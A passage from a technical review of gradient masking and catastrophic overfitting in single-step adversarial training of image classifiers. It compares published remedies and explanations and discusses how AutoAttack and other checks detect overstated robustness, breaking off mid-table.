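∇ℓ = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ)

Multiplying all the logits by a factor s > 0 changes no predictions, so the decision boundary stays the same. The loss gradient becomes −s∇m / (1 + eˢᵐ), which is tiny when s is close to zero or sm is large.

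Suppose the logits are multiplied by s, and a perturbation lowers an image's margin from 2 to −1. With s = 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 88% to 27%. With s = 0.1, it falls only from 55% to 47.5%, and a penalty on the squared logit difference is a hundred times smaller, but the same perturbation still causes a misclassification. With s = 10, the outputs at the original image are saturated, with probabilities very close to one and zero, and the loss gradient there is almost six million times smaller than with s = 1.

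Pan describes the saturated case as a possible route to catastrophic overfitting. Training can raise the margins without changing any clean prediction. Attacks with few steps then stall on the flat part of the loss, while attacks with more steps still reach the decision boundary.

Unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, scaling alone would not fool FGSM or PGD, because both use only the gradient's sign. Masking also requires uneven flattening. If the outputs hardly change close to the image but change quickly farther out, small ripples near the image can determine the gradient's sign, as they did in the one-pixel example. An attack that gets stuck there finds only small output differences, so the penalty is low. Cross-entropy on clean images does little to prevent this, because it rewards a positive margin at the image, not a distant boundary.

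### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

The clearest failures came from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They proposed three penalties:

- **Adversarial logit pairing** adds λ‖z(x) − z(x_adv)‖₂² to the adversarial training loss, where x_adv comes from a PGD attack on x.
- **Clean logit pairing** applies the same penalty to two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes.
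- **Logit squeezing** penalises the length of the logit vector.

Clean pairing and squeezing use no attack, so they add almost nothing to training time. Kannan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images in both methods, and their best results with clean pairing depended on it. On MNIST, noise alone raised accuracy under PGD to about 25%. Squeezing with noise reached 86.4%, compared with 93.2% for PGD training. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255, adversarial pairing scored 27.9% under targeted attacks, while PGD training scored 3.9%.

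Clean pairing's success surprised Kannan and colleagues, because its penalty doesn't involve the neighbourhood of an image. For two independently drawn images, the average of ‖z₁ − z₂‖₂² is twice the total variance of the logits. The penalty therefore reduces the spread of the logits across the dataset, which is nearly what squeezing does. Kannan and colleagues suspected this, so they tried squeezing. In the two-class example, both penalties are lower when s is small.

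In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps considerably lowered the network's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified only 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its target class 98.6% of the time. Around some images, the loss was lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network, but PGD could get past the bumps with more steps.

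Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for that network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the scores in their own paper came from other, unreleased networks, so the 0.6% doesn't directly refute the 27.9%. The original attacks, however, used at most ten steps, too few to distinguish a robust network from one that merely slows PGD down.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties with PGD at varying strengths. They trained their own networks for clean pairing and squeezing, with Gaussian noise. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3.

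| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same, with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing on clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, stronger attacks cut accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% for logit squeezing and from 2.8% to zero for clean logit pairing. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 random starts led to a successful attack. Training with random noise had not removed the bumps in the loss surface, and random starts in testing helped the attack only in very large numbers. SPSA, which does not use the network's gradient, also missed part of the weakness, leaving the squeezed MNIST network at 54.1% accuracy from a single start.

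Adversarial pairing fared better, presumably because it compares each image with an attacked copy of itself. On CIFAR-10, adding it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were attacked, but made little difference when all of them were (6.4% with pairing and 6.7% without). Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from real robustness or from remaining distortion of the loss.

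Adversarial pairing resembles TRADES, but TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises the difference it penalises. In adversarial pairing, the attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, while the penalty applies to the difference in logits. A perturbation can change the logits a lot while barely raising the cross-entropy, so the attack may not find it and the large difference may go unpenalised.

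### Label smoothing after a noisy start

Label smoothing can also teach a network to keep its logit differences small. It lowers the correct class's target probability from 1 to 1 − κ and divides κ equally among the other classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is then p_y − (1 − κ), so training pushes p_y, the network's probability for that class, toward 1 − κ.

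In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) used label smoothing to build a training method that masks gradients. The method adds uniform noise between −ηε and ηε, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to the ε-ball, and trains on smoothed labels. They used it to train an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, then attacked the network with 20-step PGD.

Without label smoothing, more noise raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, which fell to 0% at η = 6. PGD easily found adversarial examples, so noise followed by a single step did not cause masking here. Raising κ to 0.75 while keeping η = 6 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75% and barely reduced clean accuracy. PGD training typically gives such networks about 50%, so softer labels are very unlikely to have produced 75% genuine robustness.

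The settings explain why training did so little to make the network robust. At η = 6, if the noise is independent of the gradient, clipping cancels the gradient step for three in four pixel values, and the training images are mostly noise. With κ = 0.75 and ten classes, the targets are 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the others, a logit difference of only ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The network therefore learns nearly constant, closely spaced logits across a noisy neighbourhood, without being trained against strong attacks there.

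Naseer and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that smoothing weakens the gradients near the training data. Their formal version doesn't quite work because the inequality has the wrong sign for the correct class, but the experiment doesn't depend on it. When they used ten attack steps instead of one, the masking became much weaker. Moderate smoothing isn't a problem in itself, since Pan's training runs with κ = 0.4 stayed robust under AutoAttack.

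Wang and Zhang had combined similar techniques in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019). Their method perturbs both the label and the image. It moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and it changes the image with one step from a random start, towards the wrong class that the network is most likely to confuse with the correct one. They reported that the random start and this choice of target prevented gradient masking, and that a CIFAR-10 network kept 63.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD.

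In Croce and Hein's re-test with AutoAttack, a network trained this way scored 29.35%, half its published 58.6%. The RS-FGSM network of Wong and colleagues, which was also trained on single-step attacks with a random start, lost far less. The softened labels are an obvious candidate for the cause, but the re-test doesn't isolate their effect, since the two methods also differ in other ways. It does show that a random start doesn't guarantee protection against masking when another part of the training objective rewards masking.

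### Masking in ten-step TRADES

More attack steps don't always solve the problem. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer networks with the standard ten-step attack at 8/255 and found that some of them masked their gradients. Two CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings but different random seeds came out as follows:

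| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The less robust of these networks has the better PGD score. In the unstable run, Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced accuracy far more than PGD did, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

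Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its PGD accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten CIFAR-100 networks for each setting, with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Penalty weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

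Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 helped at β = 3, where none of ten runs with batches of 128 was unstable. Masking was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. Reducing the learning rate during training did not remove the problem at β = 1, where three CIFAR-100 runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. Nearly every run was stable at β = 6, the weight Zhang and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-10 results.

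To see when masking begins, Li, Liang and colleagues checked how well PGD had converged. For an attacked image x_k with input gradient g, they computed

ε‖g‖₁ − g·(x_k − x)

This measures how much further a linear model predicts the loss could rise inside the ball. It is zero if PGD has moved every pixel value as far as it can in the direction of the gradient, and large if the gradient at the final point points against the path PGD took. In the unstable run they studied most closely, this measure jumped at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

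Around the same time, the gap between accuracy on clean and on attacked training images shrank suddenly. In some epochs, the network was more accurate on the attacked images, so the perturbations were helping it. The weight gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady, which suggests that the output penalty caused the problem. This is essentially the same failure as in FGSM training, but with a ten-step attack. The attack no longer produces output differences, so the penalty has nothing to correct.

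Some runs recovered without intervention. In one, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142, and the convergence measure dropped to nearly zero in the same epoch. Li, Liang and colleagues think a difficult batch caused a large weight update that moved the network out of the distorted region.

To fix this, they deliberately create difficult batches. They compute the convergence measure after each epoch, and if it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never save a network whose measure is too high. On the previously unstable seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, as expected if the earlier figure had overstated robustness.

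In this remedy, noise briefly disrupts training so that the weights move, rather than setting the attack's starting point or smoothing the network throughout training as in N-FGSM. Noise may not be essential to this. Penalising sharpness with respect to the weights did not help, but Li, Liang and colleagues did not report trying other disruptions, such as a short rise in the learning rate.

### The point of comparison

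An output penalty needs a reference point, and Pan argued in 2026 that the choice can decide whether the penalty exposes the gradient or hides it. Suppose that the attack starts at x + δ₀, where δ₀ is random noise, and takes one step to x + δ. Pan's training method penalises the difference from the output at the clean image:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂²

A seemingly harmless alternative is to use the starting point as the reference, which saves a pass through the network:

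‖z(x + δ) − z(x + δ₀)‖₂²

Without clipping, the two points in the second formula differ by the gradient step ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient at x + δ₀. To first order, the penalty is the squared change in the logits along the direction of the attack's step. A network can lower it by flattening its outputs along that one direction, at the point where the attack computes its gradient. That makes the next attack less informative, which lowers the penalty further, in what Pan calls a masking feedback loop.

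When the clean image is the reference, the penalty covers the whole displacement from it, including the noise. The clean image has a known label, and its position does not depend on the weights or the noise. Cross-entropy keeps the output there correct, so the network has to bring the attacked output towards a correct answer. If the penalty compared two points near the image instead, their outputs could agree and both be wrong.

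The measurements support this argument less than Pan's text suggests. Pan writes that using the starting point as the reference destroyed the network's robustness, but the only result listed for that setup is 49.85% under AutoAttack, from a single seed, which is close to the full method's average of 50.45%. The prior-guided method also compares the attacked output with the output at the attack's starting point, although it takes that point from earlier perturbations instead of fresh noise, and Pan lists 49.89% for it. The clean image is probably the safer reference, but using the starting point instead does not reliably cause masking at 8/255.

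## Why does the collapse return after each remedy?

The collapse probably returns because most remedies make it harder for a network to develop gradients that mislead the single-step attack, but the training loss still does not penalise such gradients. Larger perturbation budgets, longer training runs and unfamiliar images can then bring the collapse back. Researchers disagree about what starts it, and have blamed the fixed length of the attack step, fragile features in the data, class-specific patterns in the perturbations, and a drift in the weights that hardly changes the training loss.

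### Errors partway along the step

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs and examined the points between an image and the end of the attack step. After the collapse, the network classified many images correctly both before the attack and after the full step, but misclassified them partway along it. Kim, Lee and Lee call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images that the network got right at both ends, tested 100 points in between, and calculated the share of these images with at least one error.

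Distortion first appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned. After epoch 72 the network collapsed again and never recovered. During that second collapse the average PGD perturbation shrank, since a small change was now enough to fool the network. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, also found that small perturbations did more damage than large ones. They suggest that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed images.

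Kim and colleagues blame the collapse on the fixed length of the step. Their remedy divides the step into c equal parts and trains on the first point that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if it misclassifies none of them. This takes extra forward passes but no extra gradients. With c = 3, training ran for 200 epochs without a collapse and reached 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.0% for RS-FGSM and 39.4% for seven-step PGD training. As a control, they ran RS-FGSM with every image's perturbation set to the remedy's average size for that epoch. That run still collapsed, so the remedy doesn't work just by making the perturbations smaller on average.

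One weakness of this explanation is that distortion and the loss of robustness began in the same epoch, so distortion may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. A fixed step is also not enough to cause a collapse, because N-FGSM always takes a full step of ε and usually avoids one. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces from Pan and Yao, the remedy scores 38.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, nine points below N-FGSM, possibly because stopping at the first error often leaves the network with perturbations that are too weak.

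### Letting curvature set the step

Teymourian and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call epsilon overfitting. Their collapsed network makes errors in both directions from the image. When they stepped against the FGSM direction, accuracy stayed high at 2/255 and dropped sharply at 6/255, the reverse of what happened in the forward direction. They attribute epsilon overfitting to perturbations that are large and too similar. If a step overshoots to a point where the loss is lower than at the original image, training on that point makes the distortion worse.

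Their method, SORA, calculates how far to shorten the step. Let s = sign(g) be the attack direction and g′ the gradient after a step of length α. On a quadratic loss, the drop in slope along the step gives the curvature, and the loss peaks at

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = s·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is linear, r is 1, so there is no peak and the attack should take the longest step allowed. In the made-up image from the earlier curvature example, the slope falls from 0.1 to −0.3 over a step of 8. That gives r = −3 and α* = 8/4 = 2, which is where the loss peaks.

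Calculating this for the current batch would take another gradient, so SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at 2ε. When ε is 8/255, the step reaches this cap whenever the average r is above about 0.68. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, starting from uniform noise in the ε-ball.

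With one set of hyperparameters, SORA avoided the collapse on all six datasets that Teymourian and colleagues tested. On ImageNet-100, it classified 57.3% of clean images correctly, against 49.4% for N-FGSM, but its advantage in robustness was smaller. On PathMNIST, where N-FGSM had failed, SORA stayed robust and classified 84.9% of clean images correctly.

An ablation on PathMNIST supports only part of the explanation. Removing the adaptive step, which matches the step to the curvature, lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random amounts per pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%, but the random start remained and may have supplied enough variety by itself.

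SORA also uses one step length for the whole batch, which Kim and colleagues found insufficient in their control experiment. The difference may be that their schedule followed average step lengths recorded in another run, whereas SORA adjusts its step length to the curvature of the network it is training.

### Fragile features in the data

None of this explains why the loss starts to curve. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tried to find out by inducing a collapse where none would normally occur. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern depended only on the image's class and changed each pixel value by β. A network can easily classify images by this pattern, but an attacker whose perturbation budget is close to β can disrupt it.

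They then trained with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the original images cause no collapse. The outcome depended on the strength of the pattern:

- **β far below ε:** The network ignored the pattern and was about as robust as usual.
- **β far above ε:** The pattern alone was enough for robust classification, and robust accuracy was high.
- **β close to ε:** Training collapsed, and robust accuracy fell to zero.

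Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by showing them images without patterns and images carrying another class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the original image. An ordinarily trained network used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, then used only the pattern.

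Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD but kept growing with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that a network must become more nonlinear to combine easy, fragile features with harder, robust ones. Once the curvature has made FGSM ineffective, training no longer enforces robustness, and the network relies on the easy features again.

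They tested this by removing from each image the part that overlapped with the space of patterns. A linear classifier could then use the patterns without interference from the rest of the image, so there was no need to combine features. With these images, none of the settings they had tried before caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, and it suggests why remedies stop working. If some curvature helps the network become robust, a remedy has to limit curvature without preventing it. A fixed amount of noise or a fixed penalty may do this on one dataset and fail on another where the easy features are more useful. N-FGSM and GradAlign prevented the collapse on the modified images but needed stronger settings for some values of β.

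The explanation is weakest where it extends from added patterns to natural images. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature goes through the same two phases, which suggests a similar cause but doesn't identify the features responsible. Fine detail was a plausible candidate. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered it out of the images, robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255 it was still 0.0% with the filtered images, so fine detail cannot be the whole cause.

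In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they calculated how much every feature in the network's last layer contributed to that class's logit on attacked images. To measure how much the classes shared features, they computed the cosine similarity of these contributions between classes and summed the positive values. After catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, this score fell to 2.1. In multi-step training at 8/255, where robustness declines only gradually, it fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end.

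Wei and colleagues conclude that losing shared features helps cause the collapse, but their evidence is equally consistent with the collapse causing the loss. They found much lower scores for shared features in networks trained without attacks, and a network whose training attack has stopped working is effectively being trained that way. The fast-training experiment covers only three checkpoints, too few to show which change came first.

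### The perturbation as a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger pattern to some of its training images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that single-step training can plant one by accident. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016.

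To test for such patterns, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a term that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average. At 16/255, RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 ended with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without this term and 14.8% with it. They take this to confirm that the triggers exist. However, the term as written depends on the signs of the gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero wherever it is defined. Either their code handles the signs differently, or the improvement has another cause.

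Zhao and colleagues' own plots also fit this account poorly. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse, but these groups overlapped completely afterwards. If each class had a strong trigger, the groups should have stayed apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation, and they call the collapse a weak-trigger case.

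Defences against backdoors helped. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images returned a collapsed network to a state from which fast adversarial training could continue, but the collapse tended to recur. Collapsed networks also had some weights far larger than the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three RS-FGSM runs stable at 16/255, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.7%, whereas an ordinary penalty on the size of all the weights did not prevent the loss of robustness. These results show that unusual weights matter, but a network could have them without having a backdoor trigger.

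### A collapse recorded every 100 batches

To see how a collapse unfolds, Pan retrained an 18-layer network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of them, in which each new batch counts for 0.05%. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds.

The table compares two successive checkpoints, 100 batches apart.

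| Measurement on the current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Finer checkpoints showed that the sharp drop took only 75 batches.

Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32, and its variance rose by a factor of at least 150. The attack was therefore becoming unreliable while the network was still robust, as the curvature explanations require. Statistics recorded once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses in the benchmark's released runs.

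The images also failed at different times. Of the validation images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% failed permanently at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had smaller margins between the correct class and its nearest rival. A second, independently trained network lost its images in a similar order. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support for the role of these early-failing images. They doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for a quarter of each batch. This could trigger a collapse when applied to the lowest-confidence images, but not when applied to the highest-confidence ones.

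Pan also looked for the part of the network responsible for the collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion had done in their small network, but found that the damage was spread throughout. Pan restored the groups of weights that accounted for most of the change, about a fifth of them, to their pre-collapse values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

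### A path the training loss barely registers

Pan's main experiment asks why training does not undo the change. For 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), with t from 0 to 1

At each point along the line, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and robustness to PGD. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path. On the six paths that ended in a collapsed network, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, mostly in about the last third.

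Where the training loss is almost flat, gradient descent moves the network neither into the collapse nor out of it. Pan concludes that random variation between batches makes the weights drift into the collapsed state, and that averaging cancels most of the drift.

The measurements are more convincing than this theory. Each path starts from averaged weights, so it mixes the effects of collapse and averaging. If both lower the training loss, the two effects could largely cancel. Whether the loss counts as flat also depends on the range it could cover. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, and with ten classes the smoothed loss cannot go below about 1.5, while a uniform guess scores 2.3. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a range of 7.5% either way would cover about a third of that gap.

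The averaging argument also has a mathematical problem. Pan states that the squared drift of the current weights grows in proportion to the number of batches T, while the squared drift of their average shrinks as 1/T. For a random walk with steps of variance σ², the squared displacement does grow as σ²T, but the average of all the positions so far has a squared displacement of about σ²T/3, which also grows in proportion to T.

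A simpler explanation for why the average survives the collapse is that it lags behind the current weights. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only 5% of it. The benchmark's released runs partly support this. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could recover, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights did. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed in 4 of 11 runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven, it lasted until the end of training, which is hard to explain by lag unless the current weights collapsed late.

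### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy does not require knowing why the collapse returns. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and no more than five are allowed.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. In 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of each collapse was at least 9.6 points below. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10 on the same seed, the first abnormal epoch went undetected, the reset one epoch later restored an average that was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Pan also tried a reset at a fixed epoch, regardless of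 any measurements, and that run reached 50.0%. The high final accuracy therefore comes from the reset itself, provided it happens before the average is damaged.

Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that uses two output penalties, both measured from the clean image. Without the reset, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The AutoAttack scores below are for the version with the reset.

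| Dataset | Pan's method | PGD training with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.77% |

A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. The scores come mainly from the output penalties rather than the reset, which never took place on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet and was needed in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10. Pan had to weight the penalties differently for each dataset. With the CIFAR-10 weights, accuracy was 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

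Pan acknowledges that four runs can establish little. If the true collapse rate were 53%, all four would still avoid a collapse about 5% of the time. Tiny-ImageNet had only three runs. The reset can also miss a collapse. In one run without it, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and nothing measured on the held-out images would have triggered a reset.

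The reset fails in plain FGSM training because the averaged weights follow the current weights into the collapse. Accuracy ended at 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark's result for the averaged weights of an FGSM run. Without a limit on resets, training reset 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that training exerts almost no force towards the collapse, because Pan measured the flat paths on plain FGSM training.

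### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Several of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. Fragile features push the network to become more nonlinear, the nonlinearity makes the full step overshoot, and the network then loses features it needed for robustness. Pan's flat paths may explain why it doesn't recover by itself.

Accounts disagree mainly on whether training rewards the collapse. In those of Tramèr and of Ortiz-Jimenez and their colleagues, it does, because misleading the attack makes the training examples easier for a network to fit. In Pan's account, the network gains almost nothing from the collapse and drifts into it by chance. Reward seems the better explanation for plain FGSM. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse. Drift would also be unlikely to produce the collapse within the same three epochs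 in all of Pan's seeds, or to depend so sharply on the budget. Drift is more plausible for methods with output penalties, where some seeds collapse and others do not.

A smaller conflict concerns what the perturbations contain. The trigger account requires them to carry information about the class. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that after the collapse, FGSM perturbations turned into fine-grained noise and no longer lined up with the class patterns in the data, although the network relied heavily on those patterns. The noise could still contain a faint class signal, but they saw no sign of one.

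### What each account predicts about noise and smoothing

N-FGSM fails on PathMNIST even though its noise is stronger than SORA's. This counts against the explanation that the collapse happens because perturbations are too much alike, since any noise that varies them enough should then prevent it. If the feature account is correct, the right amount of noise depends on the data. This fits the finding that SVHN needed noise of ±3ε at a budget where ±2ε was enough on CIFAR-10.

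If FGSM perturbations act as shared triggers, random noise should weaken them less reliably than it weakens patterns specific to one image. This prediction is based on experiments by Zhao and colleagues with "unlearnable" datasets, whose creators add faint patterns to the images so that networks learn the patterns instead of the content. When each image had its own pattern, random noise raised a network's clean accuracy from 13.6% to 94.2%. Zhao and colleagues used other defences against patterns shared by a whole class.

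If the drift account is right, noise can delay a collapse but cannot guarantee against one, so longer runs should be more likely to collapse. Results from long RS-FGSM runs fit this prediction, but they also fit the reward account, because longer training gives the network more opportunity to learn to mislead the attack.

Testing whether smoothing the loss helps does little to distinguish the accounts, because nearly all of them predict that it will. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), for example, reports that a training method based on local linearity removed the errors partway along the step. Under the feature account, smoothing should also make the network less able to combine features, because its loss cannot curve, and a fixed penalty will eventually be too weak as the task gets harder. GradAlign had earlier prevented the collapse at 16/255,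 but when Zhao and colleagues trained with it at 16/255 under their own settings, all three runs collapsed.

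## How can masking be detected, and which methods hold up under the same test?

No single test detects every case of gradient masking. The best check is to run several attacks that fail for different reasons and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. AutoAttack does this, and in April 2026 Pan and Yao used it to compare 21 training methods at a perturbation size of 8/255. N-FGSM and GradAlign stayed robust on all three datasets. NuAT was one of the best methods on CIFAR-10 but failed on the datasets with more classes. ELLE's CIFAR-10 result is an average that almost certainly includes a run with masked gradients.

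### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when an attack works properly:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
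5. A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The third sign is easiest to see with pixel values between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network has to give all those grey images the same label. If the network still has high accuracy under an attack with that budget, the attack is failing.

A collapse in single-step training does not trigger the first sign, because the network has learned to defeat the single-step attack and the multi-step attack does better, as it should. The fifth sign is more useful here. Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM fell and then rose again as the step grew. This check needs only one gradient per image, because every step length uses the same direction.

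Random sampling rarely reveals masking when images have thousands of pixel values, because random changes mostly cancel along the direction that most increases the loss. A network can classify 100,000 random points correctly and still have no robustness to PGD.

Black-box attacks are a stronger test, but they can miss masking too. A transferred attack fails if the substitute network has different weaknesses from the target. Square Attack avoids that problem by changing the image at random and keeping the changes that help, but it is usually weaker than a gradient attack. On the RS-FGSM network of Wong and colleagues, accuracy was 53.32% under Square Attack and 45.90% under a 100-step gradient attack. Masking would have to raise accuracy under the gradient attack by more than seven points before Square Attack gave the lower accuracy.

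This kept the black-box test from detecting masking on one of the networks from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. Accuracy was 59.09% under the same gradient attack and 64.22% under Square Attack, so the comparison showed no sign of masking, but accuracy fell to 29.35% under the full AutoAttack. Two other gradient attacks, which did not use the cross-entropy loss, found most of the adversarial examples that the first two attacks had missed.

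Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of gradient masking may not cover every case, so a network that shows none of them can still have masked gradients.

### More steps and more restarts

Running an attack for more steps exposes masking that slows the attack without stopping it. Using too few steps can greatly overstate robustness. After plain FGSM training collapsed in Pan's experiments, the network had 86% robust accuracy under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack broke it.

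Accuracy under a ten-step attack can also overstate robustness. When Pan trained networks using the method with two output penalties but without the reset, one collapsed network still had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Healthy networks trained the same way scored about 55% on the test images. On those test images, the collapsed network scored 25.6% under 50 steps and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

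Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out images, but the network never trained on them. The two PGD figures also come from attacks of different strength, and gradient masking that withstands a ten-step attack better than a fifty-step one seems at least as likely an explanation. Running both attacks on both sets of images would show which explanation is right.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because adding steps stops helping after a while. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, describes 1,000-step attacks with seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not lead to a better result.

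Restarts help when only some starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one start in a thousand succeeds, ten restarts find the example 1% of the time, while 10,000 restarts almost always find it. Mosbach and colleagues encountered roughly this situation with logit squeezing. Few researchers have enough compute to run 10,000 restarts per image.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, so that poorly chosen settings could not make a defence look stronger than it is. It runs four attacks and counts a success if any of them fools the network. The last column shows the largest gap between each attack's robust accuracy and that of the best single attack, across the 49 networks they tested.

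| Attack | How it searches | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps of automatic size | 89 points |
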